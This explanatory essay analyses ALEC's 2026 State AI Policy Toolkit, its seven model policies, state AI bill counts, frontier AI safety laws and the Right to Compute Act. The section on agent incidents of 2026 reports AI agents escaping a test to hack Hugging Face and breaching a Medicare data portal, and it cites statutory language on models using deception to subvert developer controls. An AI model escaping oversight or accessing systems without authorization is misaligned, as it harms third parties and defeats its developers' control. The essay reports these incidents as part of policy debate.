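# ALEC's 2026 State AI Policy Toolkit and its model legislation

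## The toolkit, its author and its seven model policies

The *State AI Policy Toolkit* by Jake Morabito (2026) is a short guide to artificial intelligence (AI) legislation for US state lawmakers. It was published by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a membership organization of state legislators that also has corporate members. The guide centers on seven model policies, which are bills and resolutions that a legislator in any state can introduce after filling in the blanks for local agencies and statutes. Morabito, ALEC's senior director of policy, recommends them as "light-touch" regulation. Under that approach, a state relies mainly on its existing laws and adds narrow rules against specific harms, such as sexual deepfakes (AI-made images or recordings that appear to show a real person), instead of writing general rules for AI.

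State legislatures matter because Congress has passed no general AI law. They have passed hundreds of narrower ones since 2023, and the federal government has begun to oppose these laws, most visibly with a December 2025 executive order against those that conflict with federal policy.

Model policies are an old device in American lawmaking. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers, has drafted uniform statutes since 1892, and interest groups circulate bills of their own. A model policy has no legal force by itself. A legislator has to introduce it and a legislature has to pass it, and either may change the text. ALEC uses the term for both model bills, which are draft statutes, and model resolutions, which record a legislature's opinion.

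### ALEC and its procedure

ALEC, founded in 1973, gives its principles as limited government, free markets and federalism. It calls itself nonpartisan, though its program is conservative. It is a 501(c)(3) organization, the category for charities and educational bodies, so individuals, foundations and businesses can deduct their donations. Morabito puts its legislator membership at more than 2,000. ALEC's own estimates of its share of all state legislators vary. Its "about" page gives almost a quarter, while *Position Statements* (2013, updated October 2026) gives nearly one-third. The fifty legislatures have about 7,400 seats, so 2,000 members would be roughly 27 percent.

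ALEC develops policy in eleven task forces, each with its own subject. A legislator submits a draft, and ALEC posts it on its website before the task force meets. The members hear presentations, debate the text and vote. A board made up only of state legislators then gives or refuses final approval. An approved policy lapses after ten years unless the members renew it. ALEC removes failed drafts from the site, according to the standing note on its draft about data centers, the *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord*. The public library of more than 1,000 policies therefore includes only those that members accepted.

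ALEC stresses in its public statement that only elected officials may introduce a draft and only they sit on the board. The statement does not explain how companies vote after a draft is introduced and before it reaches the board. The best source on that is *35 Day Mailing* (Kjose, 2011), a packet of papers for ALEC's civil justice task force, which includes the operating procedures for all task forces as revised in May 2009. Sponsors had to submit a text 45 days before the meeting, and staff had to circulate it 35 days before. At the meeting, legislators and private-sector members voted separately, and a motion needed a majority in each group. Ten members made a quorum.

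Suppose thirty legislators and ten company representatives are present under these rules. If all the legislators favor a draft but five of the companies oppose it, the draft fails, because five out of ten is not a majority. Companies could therefore block a policy, although they could not pass one without the legislators.

After a successful vote, a policy became official in thirty days unless a director asked for a formal review. In a review, supporters and opponents shared twenty minutes, and the board could then affirm the policy, reject it or send it back. The same rules divided each task force's operating budget equally among its private-sector members and gave preference for seats to legislators who sponsored ALEC models in their home states.

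At least one rule has changed since 2009, when any regular task force member, corporate or legislative, could introduce a draft. Now only legislators can. Model policies still seem to need separate votes by the public and private sectors. Minutes of the technology task force's predecessor, from ALEC (2010), record a model bill that passed both votes without opposition, and a more recent profile by InfluenceWatch, an online encyclopedia of advocacy groups, describes the same two votes. Private-sector members could therefore presumably have blocked any of the seven AI policies, though the rules in force when those policies came up may have differed from those of 2009.

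It is harder to establish which technology companies had that vote. The policies came from the Communications and Technology Task Force. ALEC says on its *Communications and Technology* page that the group has nearly 200 members from "every segment of industry", but it names no companies. The closest thing to a current list covers a different body, the advisers from business whom ALEC's board appoints. In 2026, ALEC's *Private Enterprise Advisory Council* included people from the US Chamber of Commerce, a company called AquilaAI, and two trade associations for large technology companies, NetChoice and the Information Technology Industry Council.

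Older evidence is consistent with this. SourceWatch's *ALEC Communications and Technology Task Force*, a profile from a watchdog group hostile to ALEC, lists AT&T, Comcast and NetChoice among the participants, mostly between 2011 and 2016, and gives the price of a corporate seat as $5,000 a year. None of this shows whether any particular AI developer voted on the seven policies, or how.

### The document and its release

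The release date usually given for the toolkit, March 2, 2026, is the dateline of a Broadband Breakfast news report, *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). But ALEC had the web page and the PDF online by February 25 or 26, and the website of the radio station Power 107 had covered the toolkit by February 28, in *ALEC urges states to adopt ‘light-touch’ AI regulation*.

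The PDF is about twenty pages long. Morabito opens with the case for light regulation, gives counts of state AI bills, and reviews federal policy up to the December 2025 order. The rest follows three steps. States first make themselves attractive to AI companies, then protect children and consumers from "tangible threats", and finally build expertise inside state government and remove regulatory barriers. The seven policies fill six one-page fact sheets because the two on deepfakes share a page. Each sheet has an argument for the policy, a summary and a state case study.

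| Model policy | Adopted | What it would do | State case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Compute Act | 2025 | Allow government to restrict lawful use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Montana SB 212 (2025) |
| Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act | 2025 | Bar state and local taxes that single out AI products, services or computing power | New York A8179 (2023) |
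| Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act | 2025 | Confirm that illegal discrimination stays illegal when someone uses AI to commit it | Colorado SB25B-008 (2025) |
| Stop Deepfake CSAM Act | 2023 | Extend the law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to images made or altered with AI | Virginia SB731 (2024) |
| Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act | 2023 | Extend "revenge pornography" law to intimate images made or altered with AI | Virginia HB2678 (2019) |
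| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | 2024 | Create a temporary advisory AI office under the attorney general, with power to ease rules for companies that test products | Utah SB 149 (2024) |
| Resolution in Support of Free Market Solutions (title shortened) | August 2023 | Declare support for free markets and existing law, and oppose outright bans on AI | Texas HB 2060 (2023) |

Morabito dates the resolution to ALEC's annual meeting in August 2023 but gives only the year 2023 for the deepfake acts. ALEC dates the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act to 2024. Members approved the three 2025 policies at the annual meeting in Indianapolis, along with 41 others, and the board finalized them afterwards. ALEC counted more than 1,600 people at that meeting, close to 500 of them state lawmakers. The tax act also needed approval from a second task force, on tax and fiscal policy. Under the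 ten-year rule, the oldest of the seven policies will lapse in 2033 unless members renew them.

Of the seven policies, only the two deepfake acts are mainly meant to prohibit conduct by private people. The Right to Compute Act and the tax act restrict what government may do. The anti-discrimination act restates an existing prohibition, the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act sets up an office that advises and grants exemptions, and the resolution changes no law. Passing all seven would put new limits on the state and very few on companies. This is consistent with the resolution's endorsement of permissionless innovation, the principle that people may use a new technology without prior approval unless someone shows a serious harm.

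The case studies are a mixed group rather than a list of ALEC's successes. The toolkit includes New York's A8179 as a warning. The bill proposed a tax surcharge on corporations that replace workers with machines or algorithms. (Power 107 wrongly reported it as a state law.) The Colorado entry is also a proposal, one of several ideas for repairing that state's 2024 law on AI and discrimination.

The web version of ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) credits a Montana law as the inspiration for the Right to Compute Act and a Utah law as the inspiration for the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act. Virginia legislated on intimate deepfakes four years before ALEC had a model on the subject. Morabito does not trace an enacted statute back to an ALEC text in any of the six case studies. The case studies do illustrate a common way for model policies to develop, in which one state tries a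 policy, ALEC generalizes the wording, and legislators elsewhere can then introduce it.

The toolkit links to the bill texts but does not print them, so readers who want to know what a state would enact need to look beyond the fact sheets. Morabito describes the Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act as a plain statement that discrimination remains unlawful whatever the tool. ALEC's 2025 summary of the same act includes another aim that the fact sheet omits, which is to avoid vicarious liability (liability for what someone else does) for developers who neither intend discrimination nor knowingly help with it. Press coverage can be more misleading. Power 107 told its readers that the act would prevent discrimination against AI companies, but the act concerns people whom civil rights law already protects.

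ALEC now has AI policies beyond the toolkit's seven. By August 2026 it had announced another 74 model policies, some of them amended versions of old ones, on subjects including data centers and AI. The task force's page now also includes a model act on clinical AI.

### Counting state AI bills

Morabito introduces the bill counts under the heading "a staggering amount of state legislative AI activity". The rates in the last column are the number of laws divided by the number of bills.

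| Year | AI bills introduced | States | Enacted | Enactment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 130 | 23 | at least 20 | about 15% |
| 2024 | more than 600 | at least 45 | nearly 100 | about 16% |
| 2025 | well over 1,000 | 50 | about 118 | under 12% |

Between 2023 and 2025 the number of new AI laws rose almost sixfold, while a bill's chance of passing fell somewhat. Legislators have filed a great many AI bills but passed them at an ordinary rate. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker run by a government-relations firm, notes that on average less than 15 percent of all bills in state legislatures become law. (Joseph Crosby of MultiState Associates sits on ALEC's business advisory council.)

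The totals are uncertain. For 2025, Morabito counts about 118 enacted laws, MultiState now counts 145 out of 1,208 bills, and New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts 159, excluding another 37 on data centers. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from an association of privacy professionals, cites the National Conference of State Legislatures' count of 589 bills for 2025, which is lower than MultiState's because it includes only bills aimed at the private sector. By the same measure, there were 86 bills in 2023, compared with ALEC's 130.

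Much of the difference comes from how the bills are defined. ALEC's 2023 count covered bills that were mainly about regulating or studying advanced AI, along with related terms such as "algorithm", "automated decision-making" and "deepfakes". MultiState's broader count includes self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, study committees, budget items that encourage investment in AI, right-to-compute bills and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under supervision while some rules are suspended. A legislator who files ALEC's own Right to Compute Act therefore adds to a total that ALEC presents as a sign of regulatory excess, even though not all the bills in it restrict AI.

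Morabito's series also uses counts from different organizations, both between years and within a single year. For 2023, ALEC counted the bills and the Center for Technology Policy at the University of North Carolina counted the laws. For 2024, ALEC again counted the bills, but MultiState counted the laws. The reliability of a rate that divides one organization's laws by another's bills depends on how closely their definitions match. We can check the 2024 rate because MultiState counted both. It found 99 laws out of 635 bills, again about 16 percent. For 2025, MultiState's own figures give 12 percent. The fall in the rate after 2024 is therefore probably real, but the comparison with 2023 is weaker.

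The legislative calendar also affects bill counts. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they add to the totals for 2023 and 2025 but hardly to those for 2024 and 2026. Another 23 states let bills from 2025 carry over into 2026, and a tracker may count these again.

Trackers also assign the same law to different years. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), from a law firm, lists New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most capable AI models, among the current session's enacted laws, whereas New York University's center places it in 2025. Steptoe covers selected topics in only five states and had four enacted entries by August 3, while the national total is more than twenty-five times as large.

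The most careful count so far for the 2026 sessions is in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by Brennen (2026), who directs the New York University center. By July 1, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, down from 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. Legislatures had also enacted 28 data center laws, compared with 27 a year earlier. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have kept some states from acting on AI. The legislative calendar must also account for part of the drop, because Texas and Montana both passed AI laws in the first half of 2025 and had no regular session in 2026.

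The figure of 109 is also too low for the full year. California had enacted nothing by July 1, but Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, reported in mid-September that the governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits and had many more waiting. In 2025 the states added 38 AI laws after July 1. A similar number this year would bring the 2026 total to about 147, slightly below the 2025 total. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, still described state regulation as "expanding" in the headline of its December 1 review of the year. Both descriptions can be right, since the number of laws in force keeps growing even when states add slightly fewer than the year before.

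There is no equally good figure for bills introduced in 2026. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), a running tally online, listed more than 2,028 active bills in mid-April, of which governors had signed 25. "Active" presumably includes bills held over from 2025, so the number is not comparable with the 1,208 that MultiState counted as introduced that year. According to the site, 19 laws in two weeks exceeded the total for 2023, but the University of North Carolina center found at least 20 for that year. The tracker's bill count suggests only that the volume of bills remained high.

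Brennen's count gives more detail on subjects. The most active in 2026 was companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them and enacted 14, in both Republican-controlled and Democratic-controlled states. Morabito mentions the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths that brought these products to public attention, but none of the seven model policies deals specifically with them.

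## The case for light-touch regulation, premise by premise

ALEC's *Resolution in Support of Free Market Solutions and Enforcement of Existing Regulations*, adopted in 2023, contains the general argument behind the toolkit. Under its four operative clauses, a legislature "supports a permissionless innovation approach to AI", on the view that markets are best at producing new technology, limiting harm, protecting privacy and keeping competition strong. It endorses efforts to "enforce existing anti-discrimination and other laws" against regulated businesses that use AI. It rejects any attempt to ban AI or to "significantly curtail its advancement", and it insists that federal AI rules come from Congress, not from federal agencies.

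Morabito's summary in the toolkit mentions only the opposition to outright bans, but the wording on curtailment also covers measures that undermine the principles in the preamble. Those principles include self-governance, "continuous deregulation" and, "when absolutely necessary", simple rules. A licensing requirement or a mandatory audit could therefore fall under this clause even though neither is a ban.

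The resolution was also a response to new AI rules that federal agencies under President Biden were suggesting in 2023. ALEC argued that regulators "already enjoy sufficient authority" to enforce consumer protection and anti-discrimination law. In *Resolving to Defend AI Innovation in the States*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the text "an excellent starting point" for state politicians who want to resist AI regulation.

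### Permission by default

Permissionless innovation is a default rule that puts the burden of proof on the government, not the developer. The phrase comes from the early internet, where anyone could launch a service without approval from the network's operators. Adam Thierer made it into a general policy doctrine in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014).

The opposite default is the precautionary principle. In its strong form, developers must show that a possibly dangerous product is safe. In its weak form, the government may act before the science is settled. American law uses both defaults. A company can publish a calorie-counting app without government approval, but it cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed evidence that the drug is safe and effective.

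Precaution can keep a useful product off the market, and the people who would have gained from it rarely find out what they lost. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is incoherent because delay and regulation also carry risks. But permission by default lets some harms happen before anyone acts, which is reasonable if the harms are small, visible and easy to reverse, but not if they are large and permanent. Someone could support ALEC's permissive default for AI writing software and still want AI that helps design pathogens to be shown safe before release, as drug regulators require for new drugs. The choice of default therefore depends on ALEC's more specific claims about the technology, existing law, the cost of rules and the evidence of harm.

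### A tool at an early stage

Morabito describes AI as a tool that augments people, still makes mistakes, and is in an "early phase of the product lifecycle". A good practical argument for waiting is that legislators who write detailed rules for a young technology have to guess how it will develop, and a bad guess can remain law for years.

Bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, already offer examples. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared six such state bills with European and industry rules. An early version of New York's bill had a special category for "distilled" models, small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had probably prompted this category, which the final text omits. California's SB 1047, which Governor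 Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement.

Waiting to regulate is also risky. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change while it is new and its effects are unknown, and that by the time the effects are clear, too much depends on it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls the same problem for AI an "evidence dilemma". Morabito discusses only the danger of acting too early, but uncertainty is as much a reason to adopt low-cost rules that a legislature can revise as it is to wait. California's frontier law, for example, provides for a state department to propose updated definitions as the technology changes.

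Morabito's account of AI's limits holds up only in part. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's AI, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so "augments" now covers work that no human had managed since 1859. Morabito is still right that AI makes mistakes and needs human direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task.

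Calling AI a "tool" also implies that a person used it, so the law can look to that person's intent and care. This works well for a chatbot that drafts a fraudulent email on request, but less well for an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision and may take steps nobody asked for.

### Existing law as the main safeguard

Many laws are technology-neutral, meaning they apply in the same way whatever tool someone uses. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether someone commits it with a telephone or a language model. Morabito concludes that states should usually enforce or modernize these laws instead of passing new ones, and quotes Lina Khan, a Democratic former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, in support: "novel tools are not exempt from existing rules."

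Two lawsuits from 2026 support this premise better than anything in the toolkit. On June 1, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The state's allegations include collecting children's data without meaningful parental oversight and falsely assuring users that the product was safe (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*). The ten counts rest on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). None of these is specific to AI. The state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages.

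California followed on November 16 with a suit in Superior Court in San Francisco, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A Republican and a Democratic attorney general have both found grounds for action in existing law.

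Whether they can win is less clear. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water, and courts disagree about whether it covers products. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to extend it to products and threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. An AI company facing such an open-ended claim may find existing law less predictable than a narrow new statute, and therefore not especially light-touch.

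Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) offers a more general way to choose between lawsuits after harm and rules in advance. Lawsuits work well when companies understand their risks better than the government does and when running a regulator would be expensive. Rules work better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. A company whose model contributed to a mass-casualty attack could not compensate everyone, and a job applicant who does not know that software rejected the application will probably not sue.

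By these tests, ALEC's premise is fairly strong for ordinary consumer harms and weak for catastrophes. But developers know more than regulators about catastrophic risks, which is a reason to leave much of the detail in any rule to them.

Morabito's historical evidence is the internet, which flourished under the "light-touch" approach that began with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. But that act also contained Section 230, a new exemption from existing law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The internet's growth is therefore weak evidence of how an industry does when existing law applies to it in full.

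### What broad rules cost

According to Morabito, broad AI rules would "increase the barrier to entry for new companies" and so protect the largest firms. A compliance program has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. The toolkit cites no study that measures this effect. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018.

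*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares the change in venture-capital deals for EU technology companies after the law took effect with the change for US companies over the same period, so that a worldwide boom or slump would cancel out. Relative to US deals, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. The study covers only the first few months after the law took effect. Some of the gap may also be money that investors moved from Europe to the United States, which this method would count twice.

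*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, examines the GDPR's effect on incumbents. They recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, the use of suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained the most. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising.

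The cost figures for AI rules themselves are mainly forecasts. Renda and colleagues (2021), in a study for the European Commission's impact assessment of the EU AI Act, listed the tasks compliance would require and calculated the cost of the staff time. They estimated that a supplier of high-risk AI with no quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. That annual cost would be 7 percent of revenue for a company with sales of €1 million, and about 0.01 percent for one with sales of €500 million.

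I would expect these findings to carry over best to laws that put duties on many ordinary businesses.

Colorado's 2024 law on AI and discrimination is the closest state parallel to the GDPR. The GDPR studies are much less relevant to frontier laws, which apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve most duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above the computing threshold, all from OpenAI and xAI. The true number is probably higher, since developers often keep their training figures secret, but few start-ups can have trained one. The studies also measure only the GDPR's costs, not the value of the privacy people gained.

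### Proven harms and frontier models

Morabito asks lawmakers to start from facts instead of "hypothetical fears or science-fiction narratives". People can imagine unlimited harms, and a legislature that tried to prevent them all would restrict much useful work. Narrow rules are also easier to write for documented harms, such as sexual deepfakes. ALEC Action, ALEC's sister organization, made this argument against SB 1047, which it said could make developers liable for abuse by others. It wanted any necessary rules to be "narrow in scope" and to "address concrete harms".

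Requiring proof of harm before regulating is hardest to justify for catastrophic risks, because the first proof may be the catastrophe itself. Suppose safety rules cost the industry $10 million a year. They pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. But nobody can measure such a small change in probability, and the same arithmetic would justify almost any rule if the imagined disaster were big enough. A sensible standard has to require more evidence than speculation without waiting for a disaster to happen. Tests of dangerous capabilities and records of near misses are the obvious candidates for that evidence.

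ALEC's toolkit has no model policy for frontier AI models. Three states have passed laws on them: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

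The table draws on Gluck's clause-by-clause chart in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) and on *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, 2028 for the safety framework and audits |
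| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

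All three laws center on a safety framework, in which a large developer describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it protects its models from theft and how it manages risks from using a model internally. The developer chooses most of the content but must follow what it publishes. No state approves a model before release. New York and Illinois come closest to requiring permission, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without a current registration, but registering means filing names, addresses and ownership details.

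Some of ALEC's usual allies find this acceptable. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, describes mandated transparency in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The duties also overlap considerably. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, sees the three statutes as apparently coordinated, and Latham & Watkins expect that developers who already comply in California and New York will need only "modest adjustments" for Illinois until the audits begin. The audits may be harder because few firms combine auditing experience with AI safety expertise.

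Opponents argue that models are the wrong thing to regulate. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (City Journal op-ed, 2025) argued that an earlier version of the RAISE Act would turn "a technical challenge into a bureaucratic burden" by treating models as the main point of control. This objection has some force for weapons, where controlling dangerous materials may do more good than regulating models, but less for a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

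### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

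The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which follows California's law closely, lists four kinds:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
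- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The statute lists a cyberattack without human oversight as one of the ways a catastrophe can occur, but an attack that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion has to be reported only if it fits the deception clause. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

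In another case besides the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. OpenAI has published a series of such cases, including the six in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 known incidents of "loss of control", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a secondhand account of British press reports. It does not identify the incidents, so the number deserves little weight.

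ALEC's toolkit sets a standard of "tangible, proven threats" and "concrete, non-speculative harms". The intrusions by AI agents meet this standard, because unauthorized access to other people's computers is concrete and the developer has acknowledged that it happened. The incidents show that a frontier developer can lose control of an agent during testing, which many people would have called science fiction when ALEC adopted its resolution. They do not show that a model can cause mass casualties, and they are no evidence about biological weapons.

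ALEC could accept all this and reply that hacking is already illegal. But the main federal computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally gain access without authorization, and it is unclear who had that intention if an agent picked the target itself. California's suit avoids this problem by relying on nuisance and unfair competition claims. OpenAI has answered that the state is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

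ALEC could also cite OpenAI's voluntary disclosure of many of the cases as support for self-governance. But Australia waited about three months, and under voluntary disclosure the company chooses what to reveal and when. A short requirement to report serious intrusions by AI agents, with a lower damage threshold than SB 53's, would address a proven harm with a narrow rule and fit ALEC's criteria better than the frontier laws do.

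*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links OpenAI's request for stricter rules to the Hugging Face attack. A company that has just had such an accident may sincerely want common standards. The request also fits ALEC's argument about incumbents, since a large company can afford to comply with rules that hold back its competitors. The $500 million revenue threshold limits this advantage, as long as any amendment keeps it.

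A company may also publish a framework and then not follow it. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is correct, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

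## The right to compute

ALEC's resolution favors permission by default but has no legal force. Another of the seven policies, the *Right to Compute Act*, would turn that preference into a test that courts could apply. The Act would let government restrict the lawful private use of computing only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American judges normally apply that standard to censorship, racial classifications and a few other serious matters, and they now judge most rules about servers and software by a far easier one.

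### The text and its definitions

The operative rule, a single sentence in section 3, covers government actions that limit the lawful private ownership or use of "computational resources". A clause in the middle of the sentence adds that such a limit "infringes on" basic rights, namely those to property and free expression. A court could read that clause to mean that every restriction on computing infringes these rights and has to pass the test. It could also require challengers to show first that a restriction infringes their property or expression. Under the second reading, the act would add little to existing law, because constitutions already protect people against confiscation and censorship. The findings in section 2 support the first reading, since they apply the test to "any restrictions" on private computing.

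The definitions are broad. Computational resources are any digital or analog tools, systems or infrastructure that help anyone compute, store, send or use information. ALEC's examples include hardware, software, sensors, networks and cryptography. Read literally, the term covers a phone, a doorbell camera, a slot machine and a paper ledger. A "government action" can be a law, ordinance, policy, permit, test or administrative practice that restricts the "common or intended use" of such a resource by its owner or the owner's guests. It can come from any level of government from the state down to a town.

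A public school that makes pupils lock away their phones all day restricts the common use of a computing device by its owner, so it would have to show a compelling interest. Preventing distraction in class might qualify, but a pupil could reply that a ban during lessons alone would achieve it. The definition does not exclude pupils' phones, though legislators who sponsor the act are presumably not thinking of them.

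The word "lawful" keeps the act from protecting fraud or theft by computer. But a city that bans some use of AI could argue that the ban makes the use unlawful and therefore unprotected. A court would presumably ask whether the use was lawful apart from the challenged ban, since otherwise the act would have no effect.

The text gives four examples of compelling interests:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy
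- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping common law nuisances from physical data centers

A government may argue for other interests, but they must be "of the highest order" and impossible to achieve by less restrictive means. Courts usually ask separately whether a goal is important enough and whether the rule is needed to reach it, but this definition combines the two questions. Safe drinking water, for example, might not count as compelling if a milder rule could protect it. The result would probably be the same in most cases, since a rule with a milder alternative fails the tailoring requirement anyway. A rule can also fail even if it serves a listed interest. If a city banned all image-generating software, the ban would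 reduce deepfakes but still fail, because the city could prohibit only the harmful ones.

The act does not expressly give anyone the right to sue, and it provides for no damages. Someone who objects to a rule would have to use general procedures, such as asking a court to declare the rule invalid or raising the act as a defense against enforcement.

### Strict scrutiny and rational-basis review

Rational-basis review is the ordinary test for economic regulation. A rule passes if it has some reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose. The challenger has the burden of proof, and the government needs no evidence that the rule works. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the US Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices accepted that the law might often be wasteful, but found it sufficient that the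 legislature could have believed it would lead more people to have their eyes examined.

Strict scrutiny requires the government to identify a compelling interest, prove that the rule serves it and show that no less restrictive rule would achieve it. California's ban on selling violent video games to minors failed this test in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The state's studies linked the games to aggression but did not prove that the games caused it, and the Court held that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because the state bore the risk of uncertainty. The industry's voluntary ratings also already dealt with much of the problem.

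Adam Winkler's *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (2006) found that federal courts upheld about 30 percent of the laws they examined under strict scrutiny between 1990 and 2003. Still, a change from rational-basis review to strict scrutiny would decide many cases about AI, because evidence of harm is often incomplete and courts would resolve that uncertainty in favor of the company instead of the government.

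Some computing already has stronger protection than opticians had. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The act would matter most for rules that have little to do with expression, such as zoning, permits and safety conditions. NetChoice (2026) supports stricter review of such rules. It told New Hampshire legislators that strict scrutiny is "essential for fostering innovation" and that heavy compliance burdens can amount to a ban even when nobody intends one.

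### From Montana's law to the model

Most of the wording in ALEC's model comes from Montana's SB 212, which State Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored and the governor signed in April 2025. It was the first law of its kind, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the right to compute on the state constitution's provisions on property and free expression. ALEC kept only property in its findings, though section 3 of its model still includes both rights.

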